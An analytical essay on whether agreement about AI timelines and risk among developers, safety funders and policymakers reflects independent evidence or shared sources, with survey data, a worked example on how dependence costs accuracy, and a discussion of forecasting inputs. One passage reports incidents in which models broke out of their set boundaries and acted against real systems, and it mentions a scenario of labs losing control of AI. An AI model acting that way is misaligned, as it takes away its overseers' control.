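# Correlated beliefs about AI timelines and risk among developers, funders and policymakers

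## What does it mean for beliefs about AI to be correlated?

Developers of advanced AI, funders of research on its risks and people who advise governments about it often give similar answers when asked when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Their beliefs are correlated, meaning that one person's answer helps you guess the next person's. They may agree because the evidence points one way and they have all noticed, or because they got the answer from one another. Anyone who relies on expert opinion about AI has to work out how much of the agreement comes from each.

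Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, uses the term "San Francisco consensus" for three premises that he says most of those leading AI development share (*The San Francisco Consensus*, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, 2025). They think that ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress (the so-called scaling laws). Many of them expect superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within two to five years. And they think the benefits to humanity will be unprecedented.

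Schmidt's dates vary a little from talk to talk, and so does the event he attaches to them. In Paris in July 2025, he gave the San Francisco range as two to six years, with an average of three, until "the entire world will change", according to Sadki (2025), in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. At Harvard that December, he gave two years until recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI starts to improve itself. In a March 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he gave two to three years until "essentially a superintelligence moment". Counting from each talk, the Paris average and the two later estimates fall between late 2027 and early 2029.

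Schmidt, a former technology executive, also takes these views to governments. He chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as Project Syndicate's *AI Wars* notes, and he told the Paris audience that his message to governments about AI is "You're not prepared for it." In March 2025 he published a paper on US superintelligence policy with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Nolan (2025) reports that the three jointly advised against a congressional commission's proposal for a project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme.

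Schmidt said in Paris that the agreement is real but doesn't make the consensus true. In his essay, he points out that many people in Silicon Valley were too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s. He also notes that some leading thinkers doubt that today's language models lead to AGI at all, that Europeans tend to be more sceptical about the pace, and that China has been less focused on reaching AGI. If a minister hears "about three years" from a developer, a foundation and an adviser, it isn't obvious how many pieces of evidence those three estimates amount to.

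### Who believes what

Developers are the people who lead or work at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Funders here are the foundations and donors who pay for research on AI's risks, not the investors who finance the companies. The policymakers group includes officials, legislators, commission members and think-tank staff, because it covers both policymakers and the people who brief them.

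Developers, funders and policymakers attend some of the same events. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a Berkeley conference of a few hundred lab executives, researchers, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists, where timelines felt "uncomfortably short". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the research institute CSET, told the gathering that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Similar forecasts also reach people who did not attend. About a month later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told the defence-policy readers of Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

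An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Ideally it is a full probability distribution, because a single date leaves out much of what the forecaster believes. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, the researcher Ege Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median for full automation, the date by which he thinks it as likely as not, is 2040. A journalist could accurately report either that Erdil sees a serious chance of upheaval within about two years or that his date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%, yet Patel, who hosted the debate, was struck by how much the two agreed.

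Timelines also depend on what people mean by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer told Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, that OpenAI's Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis disagreed. He said AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics as Einstein did, as well as physical skill, and he put it five to ten years away. Altman and Hassabis could agree on everything current models can do and still give dates up to ten years apart. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He shares Hassabis's strict definition and sides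 with the five-to-ten-year estimate, ruling out AGI this decade.

A forecaster's date can also change because their beliefs have changed. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he still defined it as the full range of human cognitive abilities. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Dropping the physical requirement might explain a bit of the shift, but his words suggest that he moved his date because of what he had seen. Public dates can also be partly intended to influence people. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously.

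Conversely, two forecasts can use the same number and predict different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was two to three years away, which meant 2027 or early 2028. Hassabis gave the same interval 21 months later, but he was describing a different achievement and his dates were late 2028 or 2029. Some forecasts are too poorly defined to compare in this way. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" but, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, never defines the term, so it's unclear how anyone will score the prediction.

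The other belief is the catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes a global disaster or human extinction. It must specify an outcome and a deadline, just as a timeline must specify a milestone. Someone might consistently give 20% to an AI-assisted pandemic this century and 1% to extinction by 2035. People who agree on timelines may still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Schmidt names existential risk as perhaps the most famous split among AI experts, with "doomers" on one side and "accelerationists" on the other, and he finds a consensus that both sides share despite this disagreement.

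### Agreement and dependence

People agree when they give similar answers, whatever the reason, but their estimates are dependent only when they share information or influence. Their errors then tend to go in the same direction, so if one estimate is too early, the others probably are too.

Two people can agree with little dependence between their beliefs if they reach the same date by different methods from different data. Less intuitively, beliefs can depend on each other without agreeing, and Schmidt's timelines seem to be an example. The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025) quotes him as saying at Harvard, "If you ask the San Francisco people, they'll say two years," and then, "I double that to four years". RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organisers' summary of his Paris talk, has the same ratio, with about three years for the builders and about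 six for him.

If Schmidt simply doubled the builders' estimate of two years to get his four, any error in their estimate carries over to his. Had they said five, he would presumably have said ten. A survey would still record a clear disagreement, and might classify him as a moderate sceptic. The doubling may reflect some knowledge of his own, since he said in March 2026 that he had just spent a week reviewing work on recursive self-improvement, and that the scientists don't yet agree on how to do it. Even so, his estimate is not independent of the builders' estimate.

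Deference means adopting another person's estimate because you trust their judgement. An official with a week to write a briefing will often do better by using a good forecaster's date than by inventing one. The problem arises when someone later counts the official and the forecaster as two independent opinions.

### Three advisers who say 2032

Suppose three ministers each ask their own adviser when AI will match people in most intellectual work, and all three advisers say 2032. The advisers could have arrived at the same answer in at least four ways.

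The three advisers may have separately weighed the same evidence, such as test results, spending on computing and the pace of recent models, and each arrived at 2032. This explanation is the most favorable to the San Francisco consensus, and it has some support. Schmidt, once a professional programmer, says the new systems can do everything he could, and that the people building them are watching the same thing happen to their own skills. Many people can see that for themselves without asking a colleague. Working separately protects the advisers from one another's reasoning errors, but not from flaws in the evidence they share. If the tests overstate what the models can do, all three forecasts will be too early.

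Or they each copied the central date from the same forecasting report, without knowing that the other two had done so. The ministers then have only one estimate, which they have been given three times. Governments that took their dates from a briefing by Schmidt would be in a similar position.

A third possibility is that they copied one another. One adviser worked out the date. Another had been leaning towards 2040 but switched to 2032 after hearing it from a respected colleague. The last adviser heard 2032 from two well-informed people and saw no reason to disagree. The 2040 estimate is now lost, along with whatever the adviser who held it knew. Schmidt could be describing this kind of copying when he says that the people he works with in San Francisco "have all basically convinced themselves", though a remark made on stage is weak evidence.

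Finally, the three advisers may have been selected for their views. The ministries wanted advisers who took advanced AI seriously, and people who expect it soon are more likely to have made a career of it. Applicants who would have said 2060 didn't get the job or didn't apply. This selection could produce agreement even if the three had never met or read the same work. Schmidt's "everyone I know" raises the same concern, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to move to San Francisco and build it. The editors of the volume that contains his essay similarly complain that debates about AI's future tend to unfold "within communities of like-minded people" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

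In each of these stories, all three advisers tell the ministers 2032, so the ministers can't tell from the dates alone which story is true. A fourth adviser who also says 2032 won't help much. The ministers would need to know how and when each adviser arrived at the date, who appointed them and who else was considered. Suppose a spreadsheet error in the forecasting report is corrected and its date moves to 2036. If all three advisers are saying 2036 a week later, that strongly suggests their original date came from the report.

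Correlated beliefs will usually have several causes at once. An adviser can get the job partly for having short timelines, read the same report as everyone else, check it against the evidence and then move their estimate towards a colleague's.

### What dependence costs

A small calculation shows why ministers should care whether beliefs about AI are correlated. Suppose three government offices each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will reach some stated level before 2032, and each is wrong 30% of the time.

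If the three offices are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all copy one source that is wrong 30% of the time, that chance is 30%. The table also includes a middle case, in which they copy the source on half of the questions and work independently on the rest.

| | Independent | Copy on half the questions | Always copy |
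|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 52.2% | 70% |
| Offices disagree | 63.0% | 31.5% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 2.7% | 16.4% | 30% |
| Chance they are right, given that they agree | 92.7% | 76.1% | 70% |

Each office gets 30% of its answers wrong in the last column, just as in the first, but the government loses the benefit of disagreement. Independent offices split on 63% of questions, and a split gives the minister a reason to look again. Offices that always copy never split, so the minister gets no warning before the bad answers. Unanimity should raise confidence from 70% to about 93% when the offices work independently, but not at all when they always copy.

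These figures depend on how accurate the shared source is. If the offices all deferred to a forecaster who was wrong only 10% of the time, each office would be right more often than before. Their unanimous answer would be right 90% of the time, nearly as often as a unanimous answer from the three independent offices. But they would still all be wrong together on one question in ten, compared with about one in 37 for the independent offices.

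## How similar are the views of the three groups?

Developers give the earliest dates for AGI, from the end of 2026 to about 2029. AI safety leaders and US national security practitioners who answered surveys in 2026 put it around 2032 or 2033, and a broader panel of experts puts it around 2050. Each survey defined AGI differently. The groups disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about when AGI will arrive.

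### Developers

The heads of the AI companies mostly give their forecasts in interviews and essays, so each of them chooses what to predict. Sam Altman of OpenAI gives the earliest date. In August 2026 he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In July he had already said that the singularity had arrived, according to the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). People usually use "singularity" for the runaway progress that would follow AGI, so his two statements are hard to reconcile. On 1 December he predicted that progress would keep accelerating through 2027, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving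 'new renaissance'* mentions no new date for AGI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, though some headlines overstated his claim. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks Astra qualifies as AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which makes his claim hard to test against evidence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition, according to Business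 Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

OpenAI's research targets are easier to check because each describes a job that a system either can or can't do. The Decoder reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap that aimed for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. A target is not a forecast, though, since a company may set one that it has only a modest chance of hitting.

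Dario Amodei of Anthropic also ties his predictions to particular kinds of work. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In an essay published the same month, he argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, which would be early 2028, and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor. In September he made a vaguer prediction over a shorter period, saying he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*).

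Two other researchers at Davos disagreed with him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, because models still couldn't learn continuously or from just a few examples, and their memory and planning were weak. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, didn't think large language models would ever reach AGI. He had left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. Kahn quotes him as saying of Silicon Valley, "They're all digging the same trench." In LeCun's view, people there agree with one another because they are all working on the same approach.

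Hassabis's forecast has since moved much closer to Amodei's. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, according to Tom's Guide, and in October he said two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. He doesn't seem to have lowered his standard for what counts. According to The Free Press Journal, one test he proposes is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By October, Hassabis was also no longer running DeepMind day to day, having become Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

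Developers say much less about the probability of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has given a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within ten years. International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei declined to give a number when CNN asked him about Hubinger's estimate. He said the chance of something going wrong would be very low if the industry and governments made the right choices, and possibly higher than Hubinger's figure if they didn't. In the same interview, he said there was "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*.

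Amodei was responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon claimed that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. People who agree that AI could do this may still disagree about how likely it is, since "could" is true at both 1% and 50%. People with those two estimates would presumably want very different policies.

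### Funders

Funders are the hardest of the three groups to measure. Officials and experts have been surveyed, but there seems to be no similar survey of staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or other large donors. The nearest substitute is a poll of leaders in AI safety, the field these donors fund.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, polled attendees before the event and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The poll defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimated when AGI would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median answer for the year by which AGI is 50% likely was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Only 22%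 thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030, so most of these safety leaders expect it later than the heads of the labs do.

Attendees agreed far less about risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which when squared means that differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

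Timelines seemed to matter for how attendees would spend money. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in less. A funder whose timeline changes might therefore want to change their grants too.

This poll's sample skews towards people who have already concluded that the risks deserve attention, as its organisers acknowledged. Few people who think AGI is distant or harmless end up leading an AI safety organisation, and invitations probably narrow the sample further, because critics of the field's mainstream are less likely to receive one. The high median risk is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe, and the same selection may partly explain why the dates cluster so tightly. The median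 is even weaker evidence of what funders believe, because the published results don't separate them from other respondents. A donor whose views match the poll may not have independent support for them, since the respondents may be people the donor had already decided to fund.

### Policymakers

The best recent evidence on policymakers is a survey of 111 national security practitioners, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87% of the respondents had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included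 retired generals, former National Security Council directors and intelligence officials.

IST defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave an early date, a best guess and a late date for their arrival. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected AGI by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said it would never happen. A few rejected the question. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence aren't "useful constructs to inform policy", and others complained that companies stretch the terms to attract investment.

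The survey also asked for the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Respondents may disagree deeply about AI, or they may have pictured different events. On a loose reading, AI has already operated outside human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents disclosed in July and August 2026, in which models broke out of the boundaries set for them and took actions against real systems. A respondent thinking of such incidents might reasonably say 75%, while someone imagining a permanent loss of control might say 15%, even if the two agreed about everything else.

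Respondents gave much lower probabilities when the question named a death toll. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% gave a probability of at least 10%, and most of the rest gave one well below that. A majority put the probability of extinction within the next 50 years below 1%.

Of IST's 111 respondents, only 56 gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they find acceptable. Among those 56, 61% rated the risk at or above their acceptable level. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the sample, but the report's foreword calls them "a majority of respondents". Many of the others were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, which is sensible and not the same as thinking the risk is too high.

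IST sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. It found respondents through professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. People tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who may well think as they do. Of the respondents, 85% work on AI risks or opportunities as part of their job, and IST warns that it may have over-represented people who see AI as an important policy issue. The survey therefore gives a decent idea of what a minister might hear from an adviser on AI, but it is a poor guide to the average official's views.

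Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. They take the overlap as a sign that the coming leap in capability is large enough for quite different groups to see. They may be right, but the respondents could also have given similar dates because they had read the forecasts. The Metaculus question is also about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level intelligence in all domains, so matching dates wouldn't quite mean that respondents and forecasters agree.

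Most elected politicians seem far less engaged than this. *What Washington Says About AGI* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI. Only about 20 of the 535 members were scored as taking it seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes for 151. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. The method also can't detect private beliefs, so a member who expects AGI in 2030 but sees no electoral benefit in saying so would look the same as one who has never thought about it.

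The roughly 20 who do take AGI seriously come from both parties and disagree about what to fear. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, has said AI could "destroy the world, literally". Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, worries that if the US falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Several others on the list also talk only about China. Even if they all gave the same date for AGI, you could infer very little from it about which laws they'd support.

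*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, one of 524 in spring 2022 and one of 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the first survey, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later the figures were 22% and 55%. The harms officials most often expected were more surveillance and misinformation, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs. These results are too old to describe officials' current views, but they show that politicians can become much more worried about AI without necessarily adopting specialists' forecasts.

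### A broader panel of experts

The surveys so far each asked one kind of person one set of questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to several groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, runs the survey monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute recruited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research.

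In the first three surveys, all from 2025, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, and the differences they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. The questions covered topics such as AI's share of US electricity use, how many working hours it would assist with and how well it would do on hard mathematics problems. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. Individual experts still disagreed with each other. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%.

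The panel also expected much slower progress than the heads of the labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. LEAP described three scenarios for 2030 and asked how likely each was. On average, the experts gave 23% to the "rapid" scenario, the closest of the three to the lab leaders' predictions, and 28% to a "slow" scenario in which AI barely improves on its 2025 abilities.

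Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for AGI in a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panellists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

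The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easily lost when the figure is quoted. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, or about 60% overall. A straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the typical LEAP expert is even further from the lab leaders than the published date implies. However, the same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the panel isn't dismissing the possibility of AGI in the 2030s.

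### How much do definitions explain?

The table puts the main estimates together. The AI safety leaders stand in for funders, with the reservations above.

| Who, and when they answered | What they were predicting | Date | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | No figure |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than humans at essentially everything | Possibly early 2028 | Declined to give one in September |
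| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No figure |
| Hubinger, by September 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that can automate over 90% of roles, including physical ones | Median 2033 | Median 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| 111 US national security practitioners, April to July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 | Median 33% for AI outside human control within ten years; most put extinction within 50 years below 1% |
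| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Not part of the AGI question |

The safety leaders and the national security practitioners match most closely, with medians a year apart, even though their definitions differ. The practitioners' definition requires human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, which AI could have without being able to cut hair or lay bricks, while the safety leaders' definition requires robots that can do many such jobs. Several safety leaders said the physical jobs had pushed their dates back, and one put the difference at one to three years. If asked about computer work alone, the safety leaders would probably have given a median around 2030 to 2032. This is still near the practitioners' date, so the agreement doesn't seem to result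 from how the definitions were worded.

The 17-year gap between the safety leaders and LEAP is harder to explain. LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter in some ways. It covers every non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years, and it requires a product that people can buy. But it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas the safety leaders were predicting AI that is cheaper than people and can do most physical jobs too. It isn't obvious which of the two would come first. The different definitions probably explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained most of it. Asking LEAP's question at the next summit would be a fairly easy way to find out.

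How the surveys recruited people may affect the results more than respondents' occupations do. LEAP's policy specialists did not stand out from its economists and computer scientists, as would be expected if working in policy made people expect AGI early. The practitioners who gave IST a date of 2032 for AGI mostly worked on AI already and had been recommended by colleagues. This evidence is only suggestive, because LEAP compared its groups on the 2025 questions, not on the date of AGI.

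Timing also complicates the comparison with developers. All three surveys had closed by mid-July 2026, before OpenAI released Astra, while Altman and Hassabis gave their most recent forecasts in August and October. Hassabis shortened his forecast by several years between January and October, so panellists who answered in the spring might well answer differently now. But recent news can't explain the whole gap, because LEAP's experts were already forecasting much later dates than the lab leaders in 2025.

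The three groups agree that losing control of AI is a real possibility. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading companies signed an open letter saying so in August 2026. In IST's survey, 87% of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. The median estimate was higher among national security practitioners (33%) than among AI safety leaders (25%), but the practitioners may not be more worried, because the 33% may include temporary and fairly harmless failures, while the 25% covers only extinction and permanent disempowerment.

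Extinction is the only outcome worded similarly enough to compare. Hubinger puts its probability above 10% within ten years, while most of IST's respondents put it below 1% within fifty, even though a longer period should make the probability higher. Different definitions don't explain this more than tenfold difference, since both estimates are for extinction. However, Hubinger is one person with a job that attracts worried people, so the typical developer may well be closer to IST's respondents.

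## Do they draw on the same sources?

In October 2022, a survey asked 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many people concerned about AI risk discuss it, whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy.

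In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which ended with a link to the survey, one of the organisers had already guessed that only a small fraction of the people who reported timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, people were treating one another's dates as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". That would make them overconfident, and people who talked to each other a lot could settle on a date for no good reason. The organiser suggested that people say whom they defer to. Instead of just saying "median 2040", for example, someone could add that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most.

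Even a list of ten names can overstate the number of independent sources. The organisers thought some people on the list held highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's main report in one Open Philanthropy cluster, and Yudkowsky in another with MIRI. Kokotajlo had his own cluster. If three respondents named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano respectively, they would seem to be following three authorities but would be relying largely on one line of argument. The organisers said the answers could be grouped in other ways.

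Anyone could respond to the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the forums' users, let alone foundations or governments. The organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each person they named. They also left respondents to decide what counts as an independent impression, and it isn't obvious how long you have to examine someone's argument before it becomes your own. One commenter suspected that people avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own. Another was surprised by how many different people respondents named, but thought some of those named less often probably deferred to those named more often. If that's right, the survey understates how concentrated the sources were.

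### Biological anchors

Cotra's timeline came from her 2020 draft report, usually known as "biological anchors". In it she estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used a range of guesses from biology. If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (some 30 years) to become a skilled adult, then a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain would need. She then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and developers would increase their spending. From these, she estimated when someone could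 first afford the training run, with a median of about 2050.

In August 2022, two months before the deference survey, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Anyone who simply deferred to her should have made the same change without learning anything new about AI. The published survey results give names but no dates, so they can't show how many people did.

Some readers thought that the report's dates were still too late. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* applied Cotra's main anchors to abilities that neural networks already had, such as vision and language. The anchors implied that these abilities should have taken orders of magnitude more computation than they did. Another commenter called the report the best public model by many measures, but agreed that its estimates of the computation required were orders of magnitude too high.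 If these commenters were right, everyone who deferred to Cotra also had dates that were too late, and the report may have made its readers too relaxed. The more common worry about shared sources in AI forecasting is that they spread hype.

### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts start from measurements of what AI models can do. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

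A forecaster can turn this trend into a date with a simple calculation. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and you think AI will transform research once it can do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. That requires a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, which would take 49 months at seven months per doubling, or 28 months at four. If METR changed its estimate of the doubling time from seven months to four, everyone who had done this calculation would bring their date forward by 21 months.

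The AI Futures Project's model, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared with their own survey of national security practitioners, is strongly linked to METR's work because it uses METR's measurements as an input. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI could take over the coding at an AI company, then estimates how much this would speed up the rest of the company's research. METR's data doesn't settle the forecast date, because the forecasters also have to use a lot of judgement, for instance about how long a time horizon AI would need to do this coding.

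The link from the model to the practitioners is much weaker. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues looked up the AI Futures model and the Metaculus question in August 2026, after their survey had closed, and the match they found doesn't show whether any respondent had seen either forecast. The survey had more than 70 questions, but the published outline doesn't list one about what respondents had read.

Some of them had probably come across these forecasts, since over 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. One respondent complained that the US national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Ilya Sutskever popularised the slogan "Feel the AGI" when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, so at least one practitioner seems to have picked up the developers' vocabulary, though not necessarily their dates. Several respondents said that they had shortened their forecasts in recent months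 as capabilities arrived faster. They may have been watching the same models as the forecasters and drawing the same conclusion.

The surveys also have people in common. Two of Tkeshelashvili's three co-authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel and advised IST on its questionnaire. The two surveys share staff and methods, but they had different respondents and definitions, and their median dates for AGI are 18 years apart.

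### Who has read *AI 2027*?

Policymakers may also get their ideas about AI from stories. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and then lose control of the resulting systems. Its timeline drew partly on METR's trend, so an official who took a date from the scenario would be relying indirectly on METR's tasks, perhaps without having heard of METR.

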